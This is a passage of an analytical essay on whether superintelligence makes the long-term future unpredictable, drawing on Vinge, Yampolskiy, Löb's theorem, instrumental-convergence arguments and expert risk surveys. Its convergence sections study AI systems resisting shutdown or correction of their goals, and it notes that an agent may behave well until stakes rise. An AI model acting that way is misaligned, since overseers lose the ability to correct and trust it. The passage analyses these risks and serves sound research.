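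A long reflection would still require some permanent institutions. Somebody would have to stop weapons that could end civilisation, and stop any group from seizing power and fixing its own values for ever. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox": people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in. Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to protect a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, might itself become the permanent power people feared. He thinks values would converge much faster under such an authority than under competition alone.

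Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest an institution that resists all change except change that comes about in ways people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. For example, a constitution could let AI enforce a ban on certain weapons while voters remained free to change everything else. But the right to vote would mean little if the government could design the voters, or if one group could make enough copies of itself to win every election. The institution would also have to protect the way people form their opinions and the rules on who counts as a voter. Its founders would have to give it those powers without letting it decide what people should think.

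## Whether superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable

Anyone who predicts that AI will protect a civilisation for millions of years is predicting what minds far more capable than their own will do. Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people could not predict that far ahead. He wrote the paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, and NASA published it in conference publication CP-10129.

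### Vinge's argument

Vinge argued mainly by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. People solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine what would happen if they tried something. Machines that did this much faster still would make the future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals, and existing models of the world would stop working.

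Vinge thought science-fiction writers noticed the difficulty first, because they try to describe particular futures. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, quotes his account of running into it himself when he tried to write a story about amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

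Vinge distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is a human-like mind that runs very fast, from a "strongly superhuman" one, which is qualitatively better. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong kind, since a dog that thought for a thousand years might never reach a single human insight. His case for unpredictability depends mostly on the strong kind, because people have some idea of what a clever person could do with a thousand years to think.

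He still described several possible futures in some detail.

| Scenario | What Vinge imagined |
|---|---|
| No singularity | Computers stop improving because nobody can automate their design, and a golden age follows in which progress ends |
| Extinction | The human race dies out |
| Minds as components | Machines use minds of human ability for menial tasks, some of them obsessively devoted to a single job |
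| Obedient superintelligence | People have willing servants a thousand times as capable as themselves |
| Human successors | People become superhuman and perhaps immortal, but may grow so much that they feel little kinship with who they were |

He also made some confident forecasts. He thought no government could prevent a singularity that was technically possible, because automation gives too great an advantage over competitors. He argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable, so competitors would build the dangerous kind. The first weeks after the singularity were the only period for which he said he had nothing but analogies to offer.

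In a 1998 email discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge reduced his thesis to two points: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technology kept advancing for another few years, and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. He also ranked the possible outcomes. He put a very fast takeoff in a network of many small processors first, and no singularity, because people had failed to manage the complexity of software, second. He called such bets foolish, but someone who believed the strong event horizon claim could not have ranked the outcomes.

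### Where the black hole comparison fails

LessWrong's entry on the event horizon thesis compares the singularity to a black hole. But physicists can predict what happens at and inside a black hole's event horizon, even though no one could report back to confirm it. According to general relativity, someone who fell into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon. If they fell into the one in the middle of the Milky Way, which is about four million times as massive as the Sun, they would reach its centre in little more than a minute at most.

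The comparison also makes prediction look easier than it is in one respect. Physicists trust general relativity inside the horizon because it has passed many tests outside it. No theory of intelligence has a comparable record, so there is less reason to trust one when it is extended from human minds to superhuman ones.

The singularity at the centre of a black hole is a closer match for Vinge's meaning. General relativity gives infinite densities there, which physicists take as a sign that the theory no longer applies. Vinge similarly wrote of a place where "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", which leaves open whether anyone could find those models.

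People's view of the future may also improve as they approach it, whereas an event horizon is the same boundary for everyone outside it. Michael Lorrey, a participant in the 1998 discussion, argued that people with enhanced intelligence would see further, so the singularity would always lie ahead of them. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might think of it as a horizon. But he preferred "singularity" because the change might be as great as the difference between chimpanzees and humans, and because it was unclear whether anyone who went through it would still be the same person.

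### What the main argument proves

The usual argument for the event horizon thesis has two premises.

1. Anyone who could predict every action of a smarter agent could act as well as that agent.
2. No human can act as well as a superintelligence.
3. Therefore no human can predict every action of a superintelligence.

The first premise is plausible because anyone who could predict the actions could also copy them. Someone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play at its level by making the same moves. Predictors who use machines are an exception, since a poor player could run a second copy of the program to find out what the first would do. So the argument applies only to what people can predict by their own thinking.

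Its conclusion is also narrow, because a person who cannot predict every one of an agent's actions can still know a great deal about most of them. Suppose a chess player guesses each of a stronger opponent's moves correctly half the time, which would show considerable understanding. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row would be about one in a trillion. Even if each guess were right 90 per cent of the time, the chance would be only 1.5 per cent.

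Greater intelligence may not produce surprises in simple situations. Arbital notes that superhuman play is impossible where people already know the best strategy. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful child can force a draw against any opponent. The real world is far more complicated, but parts of it may still offer a superintelligence only one good option, which a person might be able to identify.

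Vinge's strong claim follows from this conclusion only if people can know nothing about the results of actions they cannot predict. Chess is a counterexample, because a player who cannot predict a much stronger opponent's moves can still expect to lose.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In chess, the Elo rating system gives the expected result of a game from the difference between two players' ratings. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated *D* points above their opponent has an expected score of

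*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

| Rating advantage | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent. In 11 games without draws, the weaker player would have about a one in 5,700 chance of winning most of them. But the weaker player could not name the stronger player's winning moves in advance, or they would be able to play them too. As the difference in ratings grows, the result gets easier to predict, while the moves generally get harder to predict.

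Arbital uses an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue to show that predicting moves and predicting results are separate skills. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a person estimates how likely it is to play each legal move. RandomBlue, given the same position, picks a move at random using those probabilities. If the person had no idea and gave each of 20 legal moves a 5 per cent chance, RandomBlue would be equally likely to play any of them. The person therefore has the same expectations about either program's next move, but should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly.

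If Deep Blue makes a move that looked unlikely, its opponent has probably missed something and should expect to do worse, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Knowing Deep Blue's skill and purpose gives people information beyond what they know about its next move.

### When the goal is unknown

The forecast works because spectators know that both players want to win. Suppose there is an even chance that the stronger player has secretly agreed to lose and will resign. The stronger player's expected score then falls from 91 per cent to about 45 with a 400-point rating advantage, and is just under 50 with an 800-point advantage. More skill makes the player more likely to get what they want, but it doesn't help spectators find out what that is.

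Similarly, someone who knew only that a superintelligence was extremely capable could expect it to achieve its goals, without knowing whether that would be good for people. Those goals could also vary much more widely than winning or losing a game.

An agent whose actions have repeatedly had the same kind of result may well be aiming for that result. But a chess player who had agreed to lose only the final of a tournament would play to win in every earlier round. A long record of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about an agent's goals when the agent has a reason to behave well for now.

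People might still recognise some of a superhuman intelligence's methods. In Arbital's example, explorers find a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could infer that its builders wanted to move power efficiently, but not whether the machine was a heater or a weapon.

### Yampolskiy's proof

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the argument from superior intelligence as a formal result. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof by contradiction starts by assuming that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions and would be equally smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

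The proof therefore has the same narrow conclusion as the argument above. Yampolskiy accepts this and writes that people may still do better than random guessing. He compares this to physics, where people can usually predict what a process will do without following every atom.

Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by how much an observer's beliefs change after seeing what happens, which is called Bayesian surprise. If an observer gave a plan a one in two chance and then saw the agent carry it out, the surprise would be one bit. If they had given it a one in 16 chance, the surprise would be four bits. He proposes as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. This may be reasonable for actions, but surprise at results can shrink as the difference grows. A spectator is less surprised when a grandmaster beats a beginner than when one of two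 equal players wins.

Unpredictable actions are more worrying outside chess. A chess win counts the same however many pieces the winner sacrifices, but Yampolskiy points out that there are endless ways to reach any desirable result, most of them unsafe. A superintelligence told to end a disease might succeed, as predicted, but do something terrible along the way. Knowing its goal would be enough to predict that it would act safely only if the goal also specified the harms to avoid.

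A superhuman intelligence may also use methods that people would not recognise as methods. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both had similar brains. A tenth-century jailer might take away a modern prisoner's knife but leave the radio. People today may similarly overlook a danger because they do not know the science behind it.

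Yampolskiy's proof does not support his conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. If a chess program can choose only from a list of legal moves, its programmers know that it will never make an illegal one, though they cannot predict any particular move. But nobody has a list of safe actions for the real world. Publishing the same genetic sequence might be harmless one year and disastrous the next, after someone has learned how to use it.

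He also mentions Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever produce a particular output. But this limit applies only to methods that must work for every program, including unintelligent ones, and people can still prove things about a particular program. Programmers do so routinely, often by writing programs in a form that is easier to check.

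### Trusting a smarter successor

A superintelligence would have the same difficulty with a successor smarter than itself. Research on how an agent can reason reliably about such a successor is called Vingean reflection. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue's programmers, who could not predict its moves against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. They knew how it searched through possible games, so they could be confident that it was searching for winning moves and was good at finding them.

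Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, tried to make this kind of confidence precise. Standard theory describes a rational agent as choosing the option with the highest expected value. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that this theory is unsuited to the problem because an agent that had already worked out the best option in every situation would have nothing to gain from a smarter successor. The researchers therefore studied agents that use formal proofs, while accepting that real AI systems are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs.

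Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, within some system of mathematics, that an action is safe. It plans to build a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. It cannot list everything the successor will do, so it looks for a general guarantee that any action proved safe within that mathematical system really is safe.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules out this guarantee. If a system can prove "if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. A system that could show all its own proofs to be reliable could therefore prove any statement, even "0 = 1", so it would be worthless. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

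A stronger mathematical system can prove that a weaker one is reliable, so the AI could approve a successor that used weaker mathematics. That successor would need the next generation to use even weaker mathematics. If the original AI had ten such steps available, it could approve a chain of at most ten successors.

Researchers have suggested several ways to avoid this.

| Source | Proposal | Drawback |
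|---|---|---|
| *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) | Let the successor prove theorems but not act, or limit which parts of its own code an AI can rewrite | The successor can do less |
| *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) | Replace the usual logics of knowledge and belief with ones that avoid the obstacle | A consistent logic does not ensure good goals |
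| *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) | Accept approximate trust over a limited period | Trust has to be renewed |
| Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* | Require every self-modification to come with a proof | The proof covers only the properties somebody thought to specify |

The obstacle limits what an agent can prove about itself, but trust does not always require proof. People make plans that depend on their own later judgement without proving that it will be sound, and an AI could also rely on tests and probabilities. But the safety claim requires later risk to be extremely low, and a level of trust that is good enough for everyday plans may be far too low for a long series of successors.

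An AI that recognised how hard a smarter successor would be to predict might decide not to build one. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, much as people do, including those produced by its own self-improvement. If he is right, the difficulty of predicting smarter minds might delay or prevent a singularity. However, an AI that expected a rival to overtake it might take the risk anyway.

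### Whether people are like goldfish

Vinge compared people's understanding of superhuman minds to a goldfish's understanding of people. Hanson organised the 1998 debate on Vinge's concept of the singularity. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did.

Hanson objected that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly about anything. People can think abstractly, and they have language, logic and sciences that study minds in general, so he saw no reason why they could not grasp the general nature of a mind more capable than their own. Groups of people also understand things that no individual does. He expected the future to become gradually harder to predict, with no point beyond which nothing could be predicted.

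Vinge admitted he had no decisive answer to this, though his intuition still favoured the stronger claim. Deep Blue lends some support to both, because it shows that people can understand how a mind works and still be unable to follow its reasoning in time to use it. Anyone can learn in a few minutes that Deep Blue looked ahead through possible moves and scored the resulting positions. But it examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who checked one position a second, without sleeping, would need more than a thousand years to repeat three minutes of its search.

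The programmer Hal Finney replied with the example of insects. They have no real understanding of people, he wrote, but their instincts amount to a simple model of the world that includes people. Butterflies avoid large animals, which protects them from some collectors, and lice and cockroaches thrive around people. People might similarly be able to predict the few things that mattered to them about superhuman minds.

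However, the instincts that protect a butterfly from the ordinary danger of being caught do not warn it that a farmer is about to plough up its meadow. Existential catastrophes would be more like the ploughing, an unusual human action that can destroy a whole population, so Finney's analogy is less reassuring about survival than about everyday life.

Damien Sullivan argued that the change had already happened in one sense, because organisations can think in ways that exceed any individual mind. No single person can fully understand a Boeing 747, he wrote, but companies build them. This shows that people can live with things too complex for any of them to understand. But a Boeing 747 has no goals, and the organisation that builds it is made up of people with familiar motives.

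Bostrom doubted that superhuman intelligence would make the future unpredictable. Yampolskiy quotes his suggestion that the people who created a superintelligence could influence its values, and that those values would largely determine what the world became. A forecaster could then list the values the creators might plausibly have and work out what future each would produce. This assumes that the creators would give the superintelligence the values they intended. Bostrom also acknowledged that people might know its values without being able to calculate what kind of world would best satisfy them.

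He also had a practical objection. If nobody could know anything about the world after a singularity, nobody could tell which actions would help it go well, so there would be no reason to try. Vinge himself did not accept that consequence. He compared the singularity to an avalanche and wrote that people could still influence how it started, though it might not be clear which push was right.

Nielsen considered a future predictable if people have grounds for thinking some outcomes more likely than others. The 1996 American presidential election was predictable in this sense because Bill Clinton was very likely, though not certain, to beat Bob Dole. By this standard, Vinge's ranking of scenarios was a prediction, and the strong event horizon claim would be true only if there were no evidence that any outcome was more likely than another.

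In *Singularity* (1998), Hanson wrote that it was hard to object to the phrase "qualitatively less understandable". This is a milder claim than that the future is unpredictable. It is a reason for less confidence in any forecast of safety or doom, but forecasters can still argue about the evidence.

### Unpredictability without superintelligence

The future would be hard to predict even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can know today what people will first discover tomorrow. For example, anyone who could describe in 1900 everything that physicists would know in 1950 would already have known it in 1900. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

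Popper's argument resembles the argument from superior intelligence, because in both a complete prediction would give the predictor something they are supposed to lack. But Popper's argument applies to ordinary human researchers, so if it made the future after a singularity unknowable, it would have made the twentieth century unknowable too.

Popper's argument also has similar limits. He did not think it ruled out every social prediction, and he accepted that economists could predict what would happen under particular conditions. People can also predict a discovery without knowing its content, as when someone expects a cure for a disease within 50 years but doesn't know how it will work. It is harder to predict whether the same discovery would also make a new weapon possible, which is often what matters for existential risk.

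Chaos is another source of unpredictability. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start soon become large ones. Heninger (2023) gives the example of two pinballs that start on almost the same path. They hit a round bumper at slightly different points and leave at slightly different angles, so the gap between them widens until the next bounce.

For a nearly head-on collision, a small error *e* in the ball's position changes its direction by about 2*e*/*R*, where *R* is the combined radius of the ball and bumper. After the ball travels a distance *L*, this adds about 2*Le*/*R* to the error. If *R* is 2 centimetres and *L* is 10, each bounce multiplies the error by at least ten. An error the width of an atom would grow to about a centimetre in eight bounces.

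A superintelligence would face this limit too. If each bounce multiplied the error by ten, a superintelligence that measured the ball's position a thousand times more accurately could predict only three more bounces. It might not be able to predict the weather on a particular day next year, in which case it could not predict any event that depended on that weather.

Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. The pinball will end up at the bottom of the table because the table slopes. A skilled player can also keep it in play by correcting its path with the flippers, without predicting that path in advance. A superintelligence that wanted a certain outcome could similarly correct the course of events, so it might make some features of the future more predictable than they are now.

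People can also be unpredictable to one another even when they are equally intelligent. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who learned what their opponent expected would choose something else. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, cites a proof by the economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young that in some games, rational players who do not know one another's aims can never learn to predict one another well, because each reacts to what the others do. Rival superintelligences of equal ability could therefore be unable to predict one another.

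Rapid change makes prediction even harder. If people can make useful forecasts about 20 years ahead at the present pace of change, they could make them only about two years ahead at ten times that pace. They would understand the world as well as before, but its familiar features would disappear sooner.

Hanson doubted that change would speed up as much as Vinge expected. He pointed out that computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the general rate of progress. Yudkowsky replied that the world would surely become incomprehensible to present-day people within a million years in any case. He argued that anyone who accepted this disagreed with Vinge only about when it would happen.

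But survival depends heavily on how fast change comes. If change is slow, each generation can watch what happens and correct its mistakes, so nobody has to foresee all of the next million years. If the same changes came within a few years, people would have to foresee many more of them. Similarly, a driver who can see 30 metres through fog can stop in time at 50 kilometres an hour, but not at 100.

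## What could be predicted without matching a superintelligence

The argument from superior intelligence rules out only forecasts that depend on working out what a smarter mind would do. A forecast can avoid this problem if it is true whatever that mind chooses, or if nearly any mind in its position would make the same choice. People have looked for such forecasts in physics, economics, the aims most agents might share, and the possibility that values will eventually stop changing.

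### Physical limits

If the known laws of physics are right, they apply to a superintelligence too, so it could not send signals faster than light. Because the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, a message from one edge to the other and a reply would take at least 200,000 years.

The speed of light also limits how fast a catastrophe can spread. If a civilisation filled the galaxy, a disaster such as a hostile AI or a bubble of vacuum decay would take at least 50,000 years to spread from the centre to the edge. So no attacker, however intelligent, could kill everyone within a century from a single place.

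The forecast is less comforting than it sounds, because a disaster that nobody could stop would doom humanity's long-term future from the start, even if it took thousands of years to reach people near the galaxy's edge. An attacker could also send weapons to every star system in advance and set them all to go off on the same day. The forecast applies only to a civilisation that has already filled the galaxy, which would take at least tens of thousands of years.

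Computation has a limit of its own. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant of nature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second. A civilisation that captured all of it and ran its computers at room temperature could therefore erase at most about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second. Even if imitating a human brain meant erasing 10²⁰ bits a second, that would be enough for about 10²⁷ brains. This limit is so high that it rules out very little. Colder computers could erase more bits with the same energy, and the limit does not apply to computation that erases nothing, which is possible in principle.

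Physics can also show that something is possible long before anyone can build it. In 1903, 54 years before the first satellite, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published calculations showing that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) recommends this method, which the engineer Eric Drexler calls "theoretical applied science", for studying future technology.

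Bostrom also proposes the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture could be false if some capability stayed out of reach no matter how much effort people made, or if people could develop the necessary technology but never did. It does not require anyone to invent every possible device, since many different devices can provide the same capability.

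If cheap means of mass destruction are possible, the conjecture implies that people would eventually obtain them, which would make the world less safe. But people might not use them, and Bostrom thinks the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. We might be able to predict from physics that a weapon would work, but not whether a defence would be ready first.

### Aims that most minds might share

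In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals from being changed and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. Bostrom later argued similarly that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these help with so many different final goals. He called this "instrumental convergence".

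Suppose an AI system's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It will calculate more if it stays switched on, and more still if it acquires more computers. So it has a reason to resist being switched off, even though survival is not itself a goal. Bostrom thinks greater intelligence makes this kind of forecast more useful, because a more intelligent agent is less likely to overlook what would help it.

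The forecast assumes that the system has goals, pursues them effectively and has no other goal that would hold it back. Philosophers have also questioned whether the conclusion follows. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, an AI system whose only goal was to bring somebody milk as soon as possible would be slower if it gathered resources first.

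Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose desires are chosen at random and asks which choices those desires would favour. He finds a tendency to leave less to chance, to keep its desires unchanged and to prefer choices that lead to more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources, new technology or greater intelligence.

An AI system might prefer to survive because survival leaves it more choices. Suppose it can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later pick any of nine others. If its goals are random, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a nine in ten chance that its favourite requires staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general versions of this result in 2021.

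Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such results depend too much on how someone counts the outcomes. He imagines replacing the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a place an AI system could never leave but where it could move freely between many harmless states, such as counting sheep. If there were 90 of these states, the same calculation would give the system a 10 in 11 chance of choosing Dreamland. If that is right, developers could make AI safe by teaching it about Dreamland. But if a clever system would see that all 90 states were much the same, the calculation is wrong, and counting outcomes is a poor way to predict what the system would do.

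Thorstad also points out that wanting power is different from wanting it enough to ruin humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, someone has to show that AI systems would care too little about people to be held back in the same way.

As evidence that they might care enough, Thorstad reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner. It refused on moral grounds. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do with real power, but it gives some reason to doubt that trained systems would have anything like random goals.

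In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the forecast that artificial agents will seek power. He treats power as the range of results an agent could bring about. If an agent in one position could bring about all the results it could in another, and more, it will do at least as well in the first position whatever its goals are. Most real choices are harder to rank, because they open some possibilities and close others.

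Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has to choose between two options. Option A lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to one in two and leaves a one in six chance of each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should choose A, because B would leave a one in six chance of that outcome. An agent that only wants to get one particular outcome should choose B, which gives it a one in two chance instead of one in three. Someone who knew nothing about the agent's goals could not predict which option it would choose.

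Tarsney thinks the forecast is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power. Most agents would want to be able to bring about nearly anything, unless they already expect to do very well or the attempt would require them to give up too much. The forecast is therefore most informative about a superintelligence with no equals. It is much less informative about a singularity that leaves many strong competitors, because seeking more power would then be risky.

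The desire to keep one's goals unchanged, which Gallow's analysis supports, matters more directly for later risk. An aligned superintelligence would have a reason to protect its goals from corruption, which would help keep people safe, but one with slightly mistaken goals would have the same reason to stop people from correcting them.

### Wages and work among emulated minds

Markets can produce results that none of the people in them chose, so an economist might predict those results without predicting any one person's decisions. Hanson applied this idea to a society of brain emulations, or "ems", in *The Age of Em* (2016). He expects most ems to run much faster than human brains, live in a few dense cities and spend most of their time working for wages near subsistence. Many would be temporary copies, as in Shulman's account. Biological humans would live comfortably on the margins of this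 society.

Like Shulman, Hanson expects owners to keep making copies until competition has pushed wages down close to costs. He told Gizmodo that the wage for each job would fall to

cost of hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + a small margin

The margin is whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

Suppose it costs $1 an hour to run an em and $1 million to train one. If the trained em makes 1,000 copies and each works for 10,000 hours, training costs 10 cents per hour of work. Adding the $1 running cost and a 20-cent margin gives a wage of $1.30 an hour. A person who could not be copied would need $100 an hour over the same 10,000 hours just to repay the training.

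By the same reasoning, ems would work long hours. If the hardware costs $1 an hour whether or not the em is working, an em that works 8 hours a day has to earn $3 an hour to pay for it. An em that works 16 hours needs only $1.50, so it can undercut the one that wants more leisure. Cheaper hardware would not make ems much richer, because owners would respond by making more of them.

According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson's baseline is that the em economy would double at least once a month, while today's economy doubles about every 15 years. Two years of monthly doublings would make the em economy nearly 17 million times larger.

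A 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book accepts emulation for the sake of argument but finds his reasoning from it not rigorous enough. A related Econlib post from the same year argues that Hanson should have spent far more time defending his basic assumptions against the alternatives. One reader of that post, who admitted he had not read the book, objected that an emulated brain would immediately demand to be treated like any other person.

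That objection matters because the wage equation assumes that owners can copy ems freely and that nobody limits competition. If governments set a minimum wage of $5 an hour for ems, or gave each of them the right to refuse copying, wages might never fall to $1.30. Countries with such laws could lose business to countries without them, but a singleton could enforce the laws everywhere. The forecast is therefore least reliable if a singularity puts everyone under one authority.

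Hanson also assumes that emulations arrive before other kinds of AI can do most human work. Developers have since built capable AI systems without copying anyone's brain, so an economy of ems may never exist. Some of the economics would still apply to other kinds of AI. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that human wages would crash if AI greatly increased the supply of labour without an equally large increase in factories, roads and other capital.

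In a textbook model where the owners of capital receive a third of all income, wages are proportional to the cube root of capital per worker. If AI multiplied the supply of labour by 1,000 and capital stayed the same, wages would fall to a tenth of their present level. If capital also grew a thousandfold, wages would not fall. To predict wages, an economist would therefore have to predict how quickly machines could build other machines, which is partly a question about technology.

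Forecasts of this kind are also better suited to ordinary behaviour than to rare events. An average wage reflects many transactions, so a few unusual employers hardly affect it. An existential catastrophe is a single event that one unusual actor might cause. Someone could correctly predict the pay, hours and population of a society of ems without knowing whether it would destroy itself.

### Why the far future may be easier to predict

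In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom points out that the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. It may be easy to predict that a traveller will have reached her destination five hours after she sets out, even if it is very hard to say where she will be after one hour.

Physicists can say with some confidence that the stars will eventually burn out, even though nobody knows who will govern the Earth in 500 years. *AGI and Lock-in* treats the eventual end of usable energy as one of the few limits on how long a stable civilisation could last. But the safety claim is about the long period before then, which such a forecast doesn't cover.

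Lock-in might also make that earlier period easier to predict. If the values of those in power stopped changing, later history would depend largely on those values. *AGI and Lock-in* compares five views of the future.

| View of the future | When the outcome is settled |
|---|---|
| Humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years | Already settled |
| Evolution will favour whatever spreads fastest | Already settled |
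| Moral reflection will lead everyone to the same goal | Already settled |
| Nobody will ever be able to predict the next thousand years | Never |
| People could make many different kinds of society permanent | Open now, but perhaps settled fairly soon |

*AGI and Lock-in* defends the last view and also gives a reason to expect some kind of stability eventually. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable condition, it will almost certainly end up in one, given enough time.

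Suppose that in each century an unsettled civilisation has a 10 per cent chance of entering a permanently good order and a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe. After 500 years, it would have a 44 per cent chance of still being unsettled, a 37 per cent chance of being in the good order and a 19 per cent chance of having suffered a catastrophe. After 5,000 years, it would almost certainly be settled, with a two in three chance of the good order. A forecaster could be more confident about whether the civilisation was settled after 5,000 years than after 500, but could not be certain which outcome it had reached.

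This result depends heavily on the good order being permanent. If that order had a 1 per cent chance per century of breaking down and leaving the civilisation unsettled again, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 100,000 years would fall from 67 per cent to about 3 per cent. In that case, the far future might be easy to predict because catastrophe would be the only permanent outcome.

People have also been wrong about stability before. Bostrom cites the economist Robert Heilbroner's claim that for nearly all of history, people expected the material conditions of life to stay the same. Technology was changing, but too slowly to notice without records covering very long periods. They would have been right for many generations before the Industrial Revolution proved them badly wrong. A civilisation that seemed to have locked in its values might make the same mistake if those values were drifting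 too slowly to detect.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

All these forecasts are conditional. For example, someone might predict that if one power controlled space, nobody could build a rival settlement around another star. This could be correct even if no power ever controlled space. To predict unconditionally that there will be no rival settlements, a forecaster would also need to know how likely it is that one power will control space, and what would happen if none did.

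The same distinction affects arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument has six steps: by 2070, it will be possible to build powerful AI agents; there will be strong incentives to do so; building aligned agents will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; some misaligned agents will seek power over people; their power-seeking will end in the complete disempowerment of humanity; and that will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones are true, whereas Thorstad restates the steps without those conditions. Someone could accept the last five steps as conditional claims and still think a catastrophe by 2070 is unlikely, because they doubt that anyone could build such agents by then.

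Conditional forecasts are often enough for making decisions. If a treaty would halve the risk of war, that is a reason to sign it, even for someone who has no idea how large the risk is. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz wrote that preparing for the future requires knowledge, close attention to the present, the ability to learn from experience and resilient institutions, but not accurate prediction. Bostrom replies that learning from experience is useless unless people can predict that its lessons will still apply, and that knowing which institutions will be resilient takes foresight.

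A claim about how safe the survivors of a singularity will be needs more. Their survival is already part of the claim, but any other condition has to be given a probability. Suppose that lasting safety is 95 per cent likely if the survivors have a reliable aligned superintelligence and 5 per cent likely if they do not. If *p* is the chance that they have one, their overall chance of lasting safety is

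0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

The survivors' chance of lasting safety is 32 per cent if *p* is 30 per cent, and 77 per cent if *p* is 80 per cent. Someone who thought nobody could know anything about *p* could accept both conditional forecasts behind these figures and still put that chance anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent.

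## Estimating survival when the outcome is uncertain

Estimating how safe the survivors of a singularity would be requires assigning probabilities to conditions that nobody has observed. The usual method is to ask experts. The main recent surveys differed in both the people they surveyed and the questions they asked.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
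| 1,489 AI researchers | December 2024 | Human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment caused by AI | 10% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | The same, with no end date | 5% |
| Specialists in a forecasting tournament | June to October 2022 | Human extinction by 2100, from any cause | 6% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | June to October 2022 | Human extinction by 2100, from any cause | 1% |

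The 59 leaders were attending a summit on existential risk and agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The researchers took part in surveys by AI Impacts, a research project that has run them since 2016. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 figure. The newer figure comes from a survey that AI Impacts announced in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and SMARTmania's Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports the result. Clancy used the same tournament, and its results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

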